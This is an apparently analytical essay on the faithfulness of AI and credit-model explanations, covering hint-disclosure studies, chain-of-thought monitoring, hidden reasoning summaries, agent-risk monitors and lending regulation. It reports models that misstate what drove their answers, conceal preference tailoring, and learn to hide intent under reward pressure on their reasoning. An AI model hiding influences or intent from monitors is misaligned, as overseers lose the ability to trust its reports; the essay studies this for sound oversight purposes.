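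In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem using general-knowledge questions that came with a user's suggested answer. They told each model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on, or "none". They also asked each question four more times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but at most once in the four attempts without it, they counted the suggestion as influential. If the model gave that answer in at least three of those four attempts, the suggestion wasn't influential and the model shouldn't have credited it.

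These are some of their results:

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Balanced accuracy averages how often a model credits influential suggestions and how often it correctly leaves out those that were not influential. Random guessing scores 0.50. Nine of the 11 leading models tested credited influential suggestions in 31% of cases or fewer. GPT-5 mini did so more often, but only about one in ten of the suggestions it credited were influential.

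Suggestions seldom changed these models' answers. For Claude Opus 5.5, they did so in 126 of about 3,400 prompts, or 3.7%. A statement that the model did not rely on the suggestion is therefore usually true, but it gives the user almost no new information, because it lowers the chance that the suggestion determined the answer only to about 3.4%.

Influence was more common on questions about popular misconceptions than on trivia. It might be even more common for decisions such as whom to hire, which may have no clear right answer, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test those.

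Asking a model whether it saw a hint may work better than asking whether it relied on one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) ran more than 9,000 tests on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned hints unprompted, but they reported noticing them when asked directly. A loan officer who got that reply still wouldn't know whether the hint had changed the model's recommendation.

Commercial assistants can also pick up suggestions from a user's emails, files or browsing history. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's views or expertise. One scenario was about a county vote on resettling refugees. The same clue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a lookup the model had apparently made with a software tool.

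The researchers calculated how often a model followed the user's preference without recording in its reasoning that it had decided to do so:

unrecorded tailoring = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 30% of those record the decision, then 35% of all answers (0.5 × 0.7) follow the preference without recording it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Users need the disclosure more in that case, because they know what they typed but may not know which of their emails an assistant has read. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in unrecorded tailoring by at most 7 points.

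### Is an incomplete rationale unfaithful?

The main objection to these experiments is that they count omissions as errors. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a model's computation is spread over very many operations, so any short written explanation must omit most of it. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor might still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly.

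In one hint experiment, at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought failed to mention the hint. The researchers then tested these chains in two other ways. They replaced the reasoning with three dots, or trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps, and checked whether the answer changed. Many of the chains passed, meaning that the answer did change. For one small model, at least half of the chains eligible for the forgetting test contained a step that mattered to the answer.

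These tests show that the model used its written reasoning, but that reasoning can still mislead. Suppose the loan officer's suggestion leads the assistant to write an argument for refusal based on income, and the assistant then follows it. The rationale would pass the test because deleting it would change the answer, but without the suggestion the assistant would have argued for approval. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

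They also sampled many chains of thought for the same question. For one model, the chance that at least one in 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the chains of thought that left out the professor were merely incomplete. But even if only a tenth of all chains of thought mentioned the professor, a batch of 16 would contain at least one mention more than 80% of the time, and a customer normally sees only one chain of thought. Extra samples also made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

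The objection is stronger against the earlier experiments than against the one by Zhou and colleagues, who asked explicitly what the answer relied on. If a model replies "none" after a suggestion has changed its answer, the reply is false, however short it is. In one example, a small model correctly answered all four times that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in *Dallas*. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, the model gave that answer instead and, in its reasoning, attributed it to its own knowledge.

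Models also give unfaithful reasons without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this in up to 13% of cases for ordinary production models, and far less often for reasoning models. These rates are much more encouraging than the hint results, although the two kinds of test measure different things.

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to a monitor, meaning a person or program that checks for bad behaviour. If a bank's engineers find "this postcode has high default rates" in one chain of thought, they can test whether postcode affects decisions, even if other chains of thought don't mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A long affordability calculation may therefore be more trustworthy than a paragraph defending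 a simple yes or no.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) adds that models are bad at reshaping their reasoning on demand, which should make it harder for them to hide things from a monitor. But when Gema and colleagues used a recent OpenAI model as the monitor, reading the reasoning detectably helped it only if the clue was in the user's message.

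Engineers monitoring a model can search thousands of its chains of thought for a few revealing ones, but a rejected applicant gets only one explanation, which may omit the postcode.

### Who can read the full reasoning?

Customers of the leading AI companies usually can't read the full chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, it announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see a summary written by a model. It gave three reasons for hiding the original: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

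According to the monitoring argument, a model's reasoning is informative only if the company doesn't train it to please users or follow content rules. Reasoning without this training may contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to see, so OpenAI hides the reasoning instead of training it in these ways. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding it had disadvantages and said it was teaching the model to include useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers.

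In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison objected to OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning, speaking as someone who builds software on these models. He took "competitive advantage", one of OpenAI's stated reasons, to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on that reasoning. Credit vendors have the same motive for secrecy.

Anthropic and Google also show summaries of their current models' reasoning, though perhaps not for the reasons OpenAI has stated. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's summaries are about a fifth as long as the reasoning itself, and that some present a check of an answer as if the model were deriving the answer for the first time.

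The chain of thought may not accurately reflect what drove the answer, and a summary of it may add further errors or omissions. For example, if the chain of thought mentions an influential suggestion 80% of the time and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the customer learns of it in 40% of cases. The customer can still rerun the question without the suggestion to see whether the answer changes, but can't compare the summary with the full chain of thought.

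Vendors that hide a model's reasoning keep the text that is most useful for finding problems and give customers a version written for them to read. Buyers who want the full reasoning can use open-weight models, although the best of these are some months behind the leading commercial ones.

OpenAI publishes tests of what a monitor can detect from its models' reasoning. It has added results for several older models to their system cards, the safety documents it issues with each model, and released much of the test material to other developers. This is more than most vendors of credit explanations publish. But a good result shows only that OpenAI's monitor can learn from the full reasoning, and is weak evidence about the summary a customer receives.

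A model's full written reasoning may also become less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If a model does more of its work without writing it down, even an honest summary of the text would cover less of that work.

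### What does training reward?

Companies train models partly by scoring their outputs, so a model can learn to produce whatever scores well. If reasoning that looks good scores well, a model might improve its behaviour or just its wording. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating on a task. They report, in a passage thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that such training can help in the short run but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can make a model hide its intent. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of their leading models.

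This is the clearest evidence that rewarding plausible reasoning can make it less faithful. It comes from tasks where the model could gain by cheating, so the effect might be weaker for a model that only answers customers' questions.

Companies have sometimes trained against their models' chains of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the scoring system while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI has reported similar accidents with several models. It found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

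Rewarding only correct answers doesn't solve the problem of unfaithful reasoning either. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found this training made reasoning modestly more faithful at first, but progress then stalled. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Training for user approval mainly affects the text users see, which is mostly the final answer. That could help explain why Young found many more mentions of hints in the reasoning than in the answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress this information. Another possibility is that users prefer short answers, and a remark about the professor is easy to cut. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't compare the same models before and after approval training.

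Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. Zhou and colleagues used the reruns to find which of a small model's answers depended on the supplied information. They corrected only the final line of each answer, so that it cited the information if it had mattered and read "none" otherwise, then trained the model on the corrected answers. This required no human labeling. The model's balanced accuracy in reporting whether the information had mattered rose from 0.49 to 0.86, with no clear loss of accuracy on the questions themselves.

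The benefit depends on which part of the output the developer trains. When the researchers instead trained the model to mention the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. A vendor could report much better chains of thought while its customers, who see only the answer, noticed no improvement.

Even after training with the better method, the model still failed to acknowledge 72% of the influential notes in its system prompt, a kind of information the training hadn't covered. The system prompt contains the standing instructions a company gives a model before a customer types anything. If a shop's AI assistant had instructions to favour the shop's own brand, customers would want to know that this had shaped its advice.

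These results suggest that it is fairly easy to make models more faithful about the information they are given, at least when the models are small. The leading models' low scores may therefore reflect a lack of effort by developers more than a technical barrier, although nobody has shown that the method works as well on models of that size.

### Did the cited source shape the answer?

Many AI search and research products attach citations to their answers, and customers may assume the answers came from the cited sources. But a source can support an answer without having influenced it. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends a drug because of a manufacturer's brochure in its files, then cites a journal article that supports the same choice. A doctor who checks the article will see that it supports the recommendation but won't learn about the brochure.

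Zhou and colleagues note that research on citations usually tests whether the cited sources support the model's answer. A model can do well on such a test by citing everything that agrees with its answer. To find out whether a source affected the answer, someone has to remove the source and run the model again. Methods such as ContextCite do this automatically.

The researchers ran a removal test on three small open models, using the results of simulated web searches:

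| Model, before any extra training | Credited the search result when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73% | 34% |

These models made the opposite mistake from most of the leading models. They usually credited a search result that had changed their answer, but they also credited many that hadn't. A user would then think the answer came from a search result when the model would have given the same answer without it.

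That mistake is harmless if the user only wants to check a fact, since a supporting page is enough. It matters more if the user wants to know how many independent grounds an answer has, or which document to correct when the answer is wrong. Each simulated result was a single line naming an answer, while commercial products retrieve long documents and use much stronger models, so their error rates could be quite different.

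### Could a rationale go in a refusal letter?

A lender could have a language model both make the credit decision and explain any refusal. Or it could use a conventional credit model to make the decision, an explanation tool to score the inputs, and a language model to turn the scores into a readable letter.

The second arrangement is safer because the lender can compare the letter with the scores. The wording can still be wrong, as it can with standard reason codes. For example, the language model might turn "postcode" into "economic conditions in your area". If the scores themselves are unfaithful, better prose will only make them more convincing.

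The first arrangement relies entirely on the rationale. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that current chains of thought can be misleading and that showing one doesn't make a model trustworthy. The European and American laws that require true reasons make no exception for reasons written by a language model, so a lender that copied a false rationale into its letter would break the law.

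It is hard to tell how many firms already do this, because they don't have to disclose what software wrote a refusal letter, and a letter from a language model looks much like one from a compliance department.

The lender could check a rationale by changing one detail of the application, such as the postcode, and rerunning it. It would have to do this several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and one changed answer might be chance. If the model refused an applicant in nine runs out of ten with the original postcode, but in only one out of ten with a different postcode, a refusal letter that cited only income would be very hard to defend.

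## What makes buyers demand faithful explanations?

Buyers sometimes want faithful explanations, mainly when a false one would cost them money. A bank that relies on a flawed credit model loses money on bad loans, so it has good reason to find out how the model works. It has much less reason to check the explanation it sends to a rejected applicant. Some remedies therefore help buyers recognise faithful tools, while others make false explanations more expensive or harder to produce.

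### Banks that check their own models

At large American banks, a team that didn't build a credit model usually reviews it before the bank uses it. According to a 2023 policy analysis by FinRegLab, these reviewers check the training data, the choice of method, and whether the relationships the model has learned make sense. Many use SHAP for the last of these. They may also raise the number of bankruptcies in one applicant's file from zero to one, two and so on, and rerun the model each time to see whether the predicted risk goes up.

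Rerunning the model shows directly how it behaves, so the reviewers don't have to trust an explanation tool. The SHAP step is weaker because reviewers look for contributions that seem intuitive. In the postcode case, a chart that attributed the model's output to income would reassure them, while a faithful chart would lead them to question the model. Banks typically assess an explanation tool before letting staff use it, but in 2023 neither they nor their regulators had a consistent way to do so.

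FinRegLab discusses, as one option, treating the explanation tool as a model in its own right and validating each use separately. A tool validated as an aid for reviewers would then need another validation before the bank used it to choose the reasons in refusal letters. This would extend the bank's existing checks to the letters, where its own interest in faithful explanations is weakest. It would also burden small banks with few data scientists.

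The rules behind these reviews became looser in April 2026, when American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It still calls the validation of vendors' products an important part of managing risk, and its definition of a "model" seems broad enough to include a tool that calculates SHAP scores. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

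Banks will probably keep checking whether their models predict defaults, because they lose money when the predictions are wrong. The change matters more for refusal letters, because a review team now has less official backing when it asks for money to run tests.

### The contest that asked for a black box

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that vendors may prefer to sell models that nobody can read. Her main example was COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner charges for it while keeping the formula secret. Rudin compared it with a model made of three short rules about age, sex and past offences, which was about as accurate on records from one Florida county. Anyone can copy three rules, so it is hard to see how a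 company could charge for them.

A model can be secret without being complex. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. A vendor can therefore make money from a simple model by keeping it secret. The vendor could calculate the true reasons for a decision directly from the model, but the defendant or loan applicant couldn't check them.

In the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, held the same year, contestants received credit data from the scoring company FICO. According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, they were supposed to build a complicated black-box model and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, submitted an interpretable model instead. The data had only 23 inputs, each meaningful by itself. The team's paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit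 Risk* (2018), argued that most methods predict almost equally well on data like this, so a black box would gain little. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports that FICO gave the team a recognition award.

Interpretable models have since found some commercial use in credit, but they haven't replaced black boxes. In AI Loves Data's *Solving Explainable AI Challenges For The FICO Score*, a FICO employee describes running repeated tests to decide how tightly to constrain machine learning so that the score stays explainable. FinRegLab found that when a lender's developers propose a complex model, they often build a traditional one for comparison, and generally put the complex one forward only if it predicts better. But by 2023 lenders were using machine-learning models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses every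 week.

A lender may choose a simple model only because it is cheaper to get approved, since complex models can take longer to review and require new tools and training. The lender then gets faithful reasons as a by-product, at no extra cost.

### Reading an AI agent before it acts

Two analysts at Barclays have been working on how to tell what an AI agent is about to do. An agent is a language model that can use other software, for instance to place a trade or send an instruction to a client. The bank may be unable to reverse such an action, so an explanation written afterwards may come too late.

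Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, read the model's internal activity just before each decision, averaged over the last 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A program called a sparse autoencoder splits this activity into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. A simple classifier then estimates whether the next step requires a tool:

p = σ(w·z + b)

Here z is the list of features, w is the list of their weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. A second classifier rates the next action as low, medium or high risk. A bank could use these results to allow an action, send it to a person for review or block it.

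Tatsat and Shater preferred a less accurate monitor with features that people can inspect, because it would be more useful for audits and for finding the cause of a failure. A classifier that used the raw internal activity made better predictions, but it couldn't show what had triggered a warning. Vendors that offer faithful explanations would hope their customers make the same trade-off.

They also tested that explanation by switching off the most important features and checking whether the classifier changed its prediction. This can show that the features drive the monitor's warning but, as they acknowledge, not that the same features drive the agent's behavior. A warning might depend on a feature labelled "credentials" while the agent is acting for some other reason. The labels are also a weak point because a language model writes them from examples that activate each feature.

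The system isn't evidence of a market yet. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes it as a research setup. An earlier paper from the project, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), covered credit risk and bias and carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily the bank's. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Tatsat and Shater used two open-weight models, but a bank that uses a closed model on the vendor's servers would need the vendor's help.

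### Publishing test results

Published faithfulness scores for named products would help buyers who want faithful explanations but can't tell which products give them. The scores would do little to persuade a lender that doesn't need true reasons, unless a regulator or journalist used them to embarrass the lender.

Testing is feasible even when nobody knows the true reasons, as FinRegLab's *Fact Sheet* concludes. It mostly takes staff time and access to realistic credit models and data. The closest attempts at a public ranking so far are the FinRegLab study, which hid the vendors' names, and Zest AI's test of its own product, which left out the pass rate. So nobody has found out how a public ranking would affect sales.

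Vendors also have an incentive to tune their products to a fixed test. For example, a vendor that approximates SHAP scores by sampling could run 10,000 samples on each application it knew the tester would use, but only 50 on each real applicant's. It could also neglect rare reasons, because errors in them would hardly affect an average test score.

Discussing whether companies should reveal how their models work, Rudin quotes research on product ratings that answers this kind of objection. It argues that companies seeking a better rating will make better products if the rating measures quality accurately. That is a good argument for accurate tests, but each current faithfulness test measures only part of what matters. Testers could reduce the problem by drawing cases from letters that lenders have already sent, so that nobody can prepare for them. They could also add a rule to a copy of the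 lender's model, such as refusing everyone in one postcode, and check whether the tool reports it.

### Sharing the cost of an independent test

In the earlier example, a lender had no reason to spend $15,000 on a test that was worth at most $10,000 to it. If ten lenders with the same tool and similar models shared the cost, each would pay $1,500, and the test would be worthwhile. Independent testing therefore helps even buyers who care only a little about quality. It still wouldn't persuade a lender to pay much more for faithfulness if false reasons were unlikely to be exposed.

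FinRegLab reports that some vendors support a certification scheme in which a standards body would periodically review their technology and controls. American guidance from 2023 also lets banks investigate vendors jointly, although each bank remains responsible for its own decision. Small banks would benefit most, because they often buy models for lack of the expertise to build them, and they need much the same expertise to check them. Larger firms have this problem too. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, cites a British survey in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

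The main drawback is that a certificate would cover the tool as the certifier tested it, not as the lender set it up. A certified product could still give false reasons if the lender used a different baseline or credit model. If regulators accepted the certificate without further checks, it would protect lenders as grievance procedures protected American employers. Who pays the certifier also matters. Rudin compares the incentives of black-box vendors with those of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and a certifier that depended on vendors' fees could face the same incentives.

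### Testing before paying

A buyer can avoid most of these problems with an acceptance test, which is a condition in the contract that the tool must pass on the buyer's own model before the buyer pays. For example, the buyer could pick 30 refusal letters at random, change the inputs behind each stated reason, and rerun the model. If the applicant's score doesn't improve, the reason fails. Suppose the contract allows at most two failures. These are the chances that a tool would be accepted:

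| Share of all its letters that would fail | Chance that the tool passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 4% |

Thirty letters are therefore enough to reject most bad tools and accept most good ones, but not to find rare errors. If 1% of refusals depended on postcode, the sample would have only a 26% chance of including at least one. The buyer could use a larger sample or add a postcode rule to a copy of the model, as above.

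An acceptance test costs almost nothing to compute, but somebody has to choose the comparison group and negotiate the pass mark with the vendor. That makes these tests most useful to a buyer who wants faithful explanations and already knows that the tool might not provide them, since an indifferent buyer wouldn't ask for one.

No acceptance tests for explanations seem to be public. The European model clauses would allow one but leave the buyer to write it. Contracts have spread other kinds of testing, though. American guidance on model risk doesn't formally apply to nonbank lenders, yet FinRegLab found that many of them follow similar practices because investors or partner banks require it. Those investors lose money when borrowers default, but they would need some other reason to care about refusal letters, such as having to pay a share of the legal costs.

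### Making false reasons expensive

Liability can give buyers who don't otherwise need faithful explanations a reason to demand them. The lender in the earlier example faced a 1% chance of losing $2 million, which didn't justify paying $60,000 more for the faithful tool. At the same 1% chance, a loss of more than $6 million would make the faithful tool cheaper. Liability can also help buyers who can't judge quality if it falls on the vendor, since a vendor that has to pay for false reasons has a motive to find them. But as Rudin complains, the companies that profit from black-box models often aren't accountable for individual predictions. For example, a mistyped answer in a COMPAS questionnaire could keep someone in prison longer without costing the company that makes COMPAS anything.

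American lenders are already liable for giving rejected applicants false reasons, and European law probably makes lenders liable too. The results have been disappointing because applicants, unlike the buyers in the laboratory market for credence goods, can't tell when they have been cheated.

Heavier penalties could also make letters less informative. FinRegLab contrasts "too many credit card payments more than 30 days late" with the standard phrase "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". The standard phrase tells the applicant less but is much harder to disprove, so a lender worried about lawsuits would choose it. Heavier penalties should come with a requirement to be specific, or lenders will avoid giving false reasons by saying as little as possible.

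### Regulators that run their own tests

Regulators can raise the chance of exposure without waiting for complaints, and they wouldn't have to inspect many lenders. Suppose a regulator tests a random 5% of lenders each year. Over a three-year contract, a lender's chance of at least one inspection is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

which is far above the 3% that makes the faithful tool worth buying. But this assumes that a bad result costs the lender $2 million. If the regulator keeps its findings private and the lender loses only $200,000, the expected loss is about $29,000 and the lender is still better off with the cheaper tool. So inspections need either serious penalties or some publicity.

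The CFPB has told some lenders to test how they choose their reasons, but it didn't publish the results. Regulators in Hong Kong and Britain are trying to build testing tools with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* describes a prototype that supervisors could use to examine banks' AI models for transparency, fairness and robustness. The page, last updated in August 2025, listed the project as still under way and gave no results.

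One of its aims is to turn a model's logic into "plain language and intuitive visuals". That would be useful if the output were faithful, but it could also give supervisors the same problem as buyers. An examiner who can run the bank's model would do better to start by changing applications and seeing how the decisions change.

Skilled staff are probably the largest cost. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training supervisors to assess explanations is "no trivial task" and that even interpretable models can be hard to understand.

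Some of the people FinRegLab consulted said examining vendors directly could ease the burden on small lenders. It could also help regulators see whether a widely used tool was spreading the same risk across the market. Examiners may have access to trade secrets that a vendor would withhold from its customers. These examinations are generally confidential, so a lender might benefit from better products without learning which vendors had done badly.

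### Should lenders have to use interpretable models?

If interpretable models were required, buyers who want true reasons could read them from the model, and buyers who don't care would get them anyway. A lender could still lie, or choose the comparison group that suits it best, but a regulator with the lender's scorecard could check any letter in minutes.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more work and expertise to build, and that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful products. To make up for lost licence fees, she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model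 to the public.

The strongest objection to strict rules is that they could keep more accurate models out of use. FinRegLab notes that about 20% of American adults, and almost 30% of Black and Hispanic adults, have too little credit history for the most widely used scores. Machine learning could help lenders assess them, especially with new kinds of data. Suppose a complex model lets a lender approve 1,000 more people who would repay, but its explanation tool gives false reasons to 2,000 rejected applicants. Banning the model would prevent those false explanations, but the lender would then turn away the 1,000 people who would have repaid. Testing and fixing the explanation tool could correct most of the explanations while still letting the lender approve those borrowers.

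Some regulators have nevertheless set strict rules. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that under standards issued in the United Arab Emirates in 2022, a bank that doesn't fully understand another company's model must treat it as unfit for use. Read literally, this requirement would rule out almost every large language model. They don't report how banks have responded.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues prefer a more flexible approach. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in various scenarios. Regulators could then allow a model that falls slightly short of their explainability standards if it clearly performs much better. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as human oversight, frequent stability tests and a switch that automatically stops the model in extreme conditions.

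For lending, this seems better than a ban, but none of these safeguards tests whether the reasons in the letters match the model. A regulator that grants an exception should also ask for evidence that they match.

Developers can also abuse the comparison with simpler models. A developer that wants to sell a black box has little reason to work hard on the interpretable alternative, and a carelessly built scorecard will make almost any neural network look good. Rudin expects the fear of public criticism to keep developers honest, but that works only if they publish enough for critics to try to build a better scorecard. FICO's contest did something similar by giving outsiders its data.

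The same rule would be harder to apply to medical images. The contest data suited an interpretable model because each of the 23 inputs already meant something. A single pixel in an X-ray means almost nothing, so someone would first have to find a way to describe the image in terms people can understand. Until then, a hospital that wants faithful explanations will mostly have to test the explanations that come with the products it can buy.
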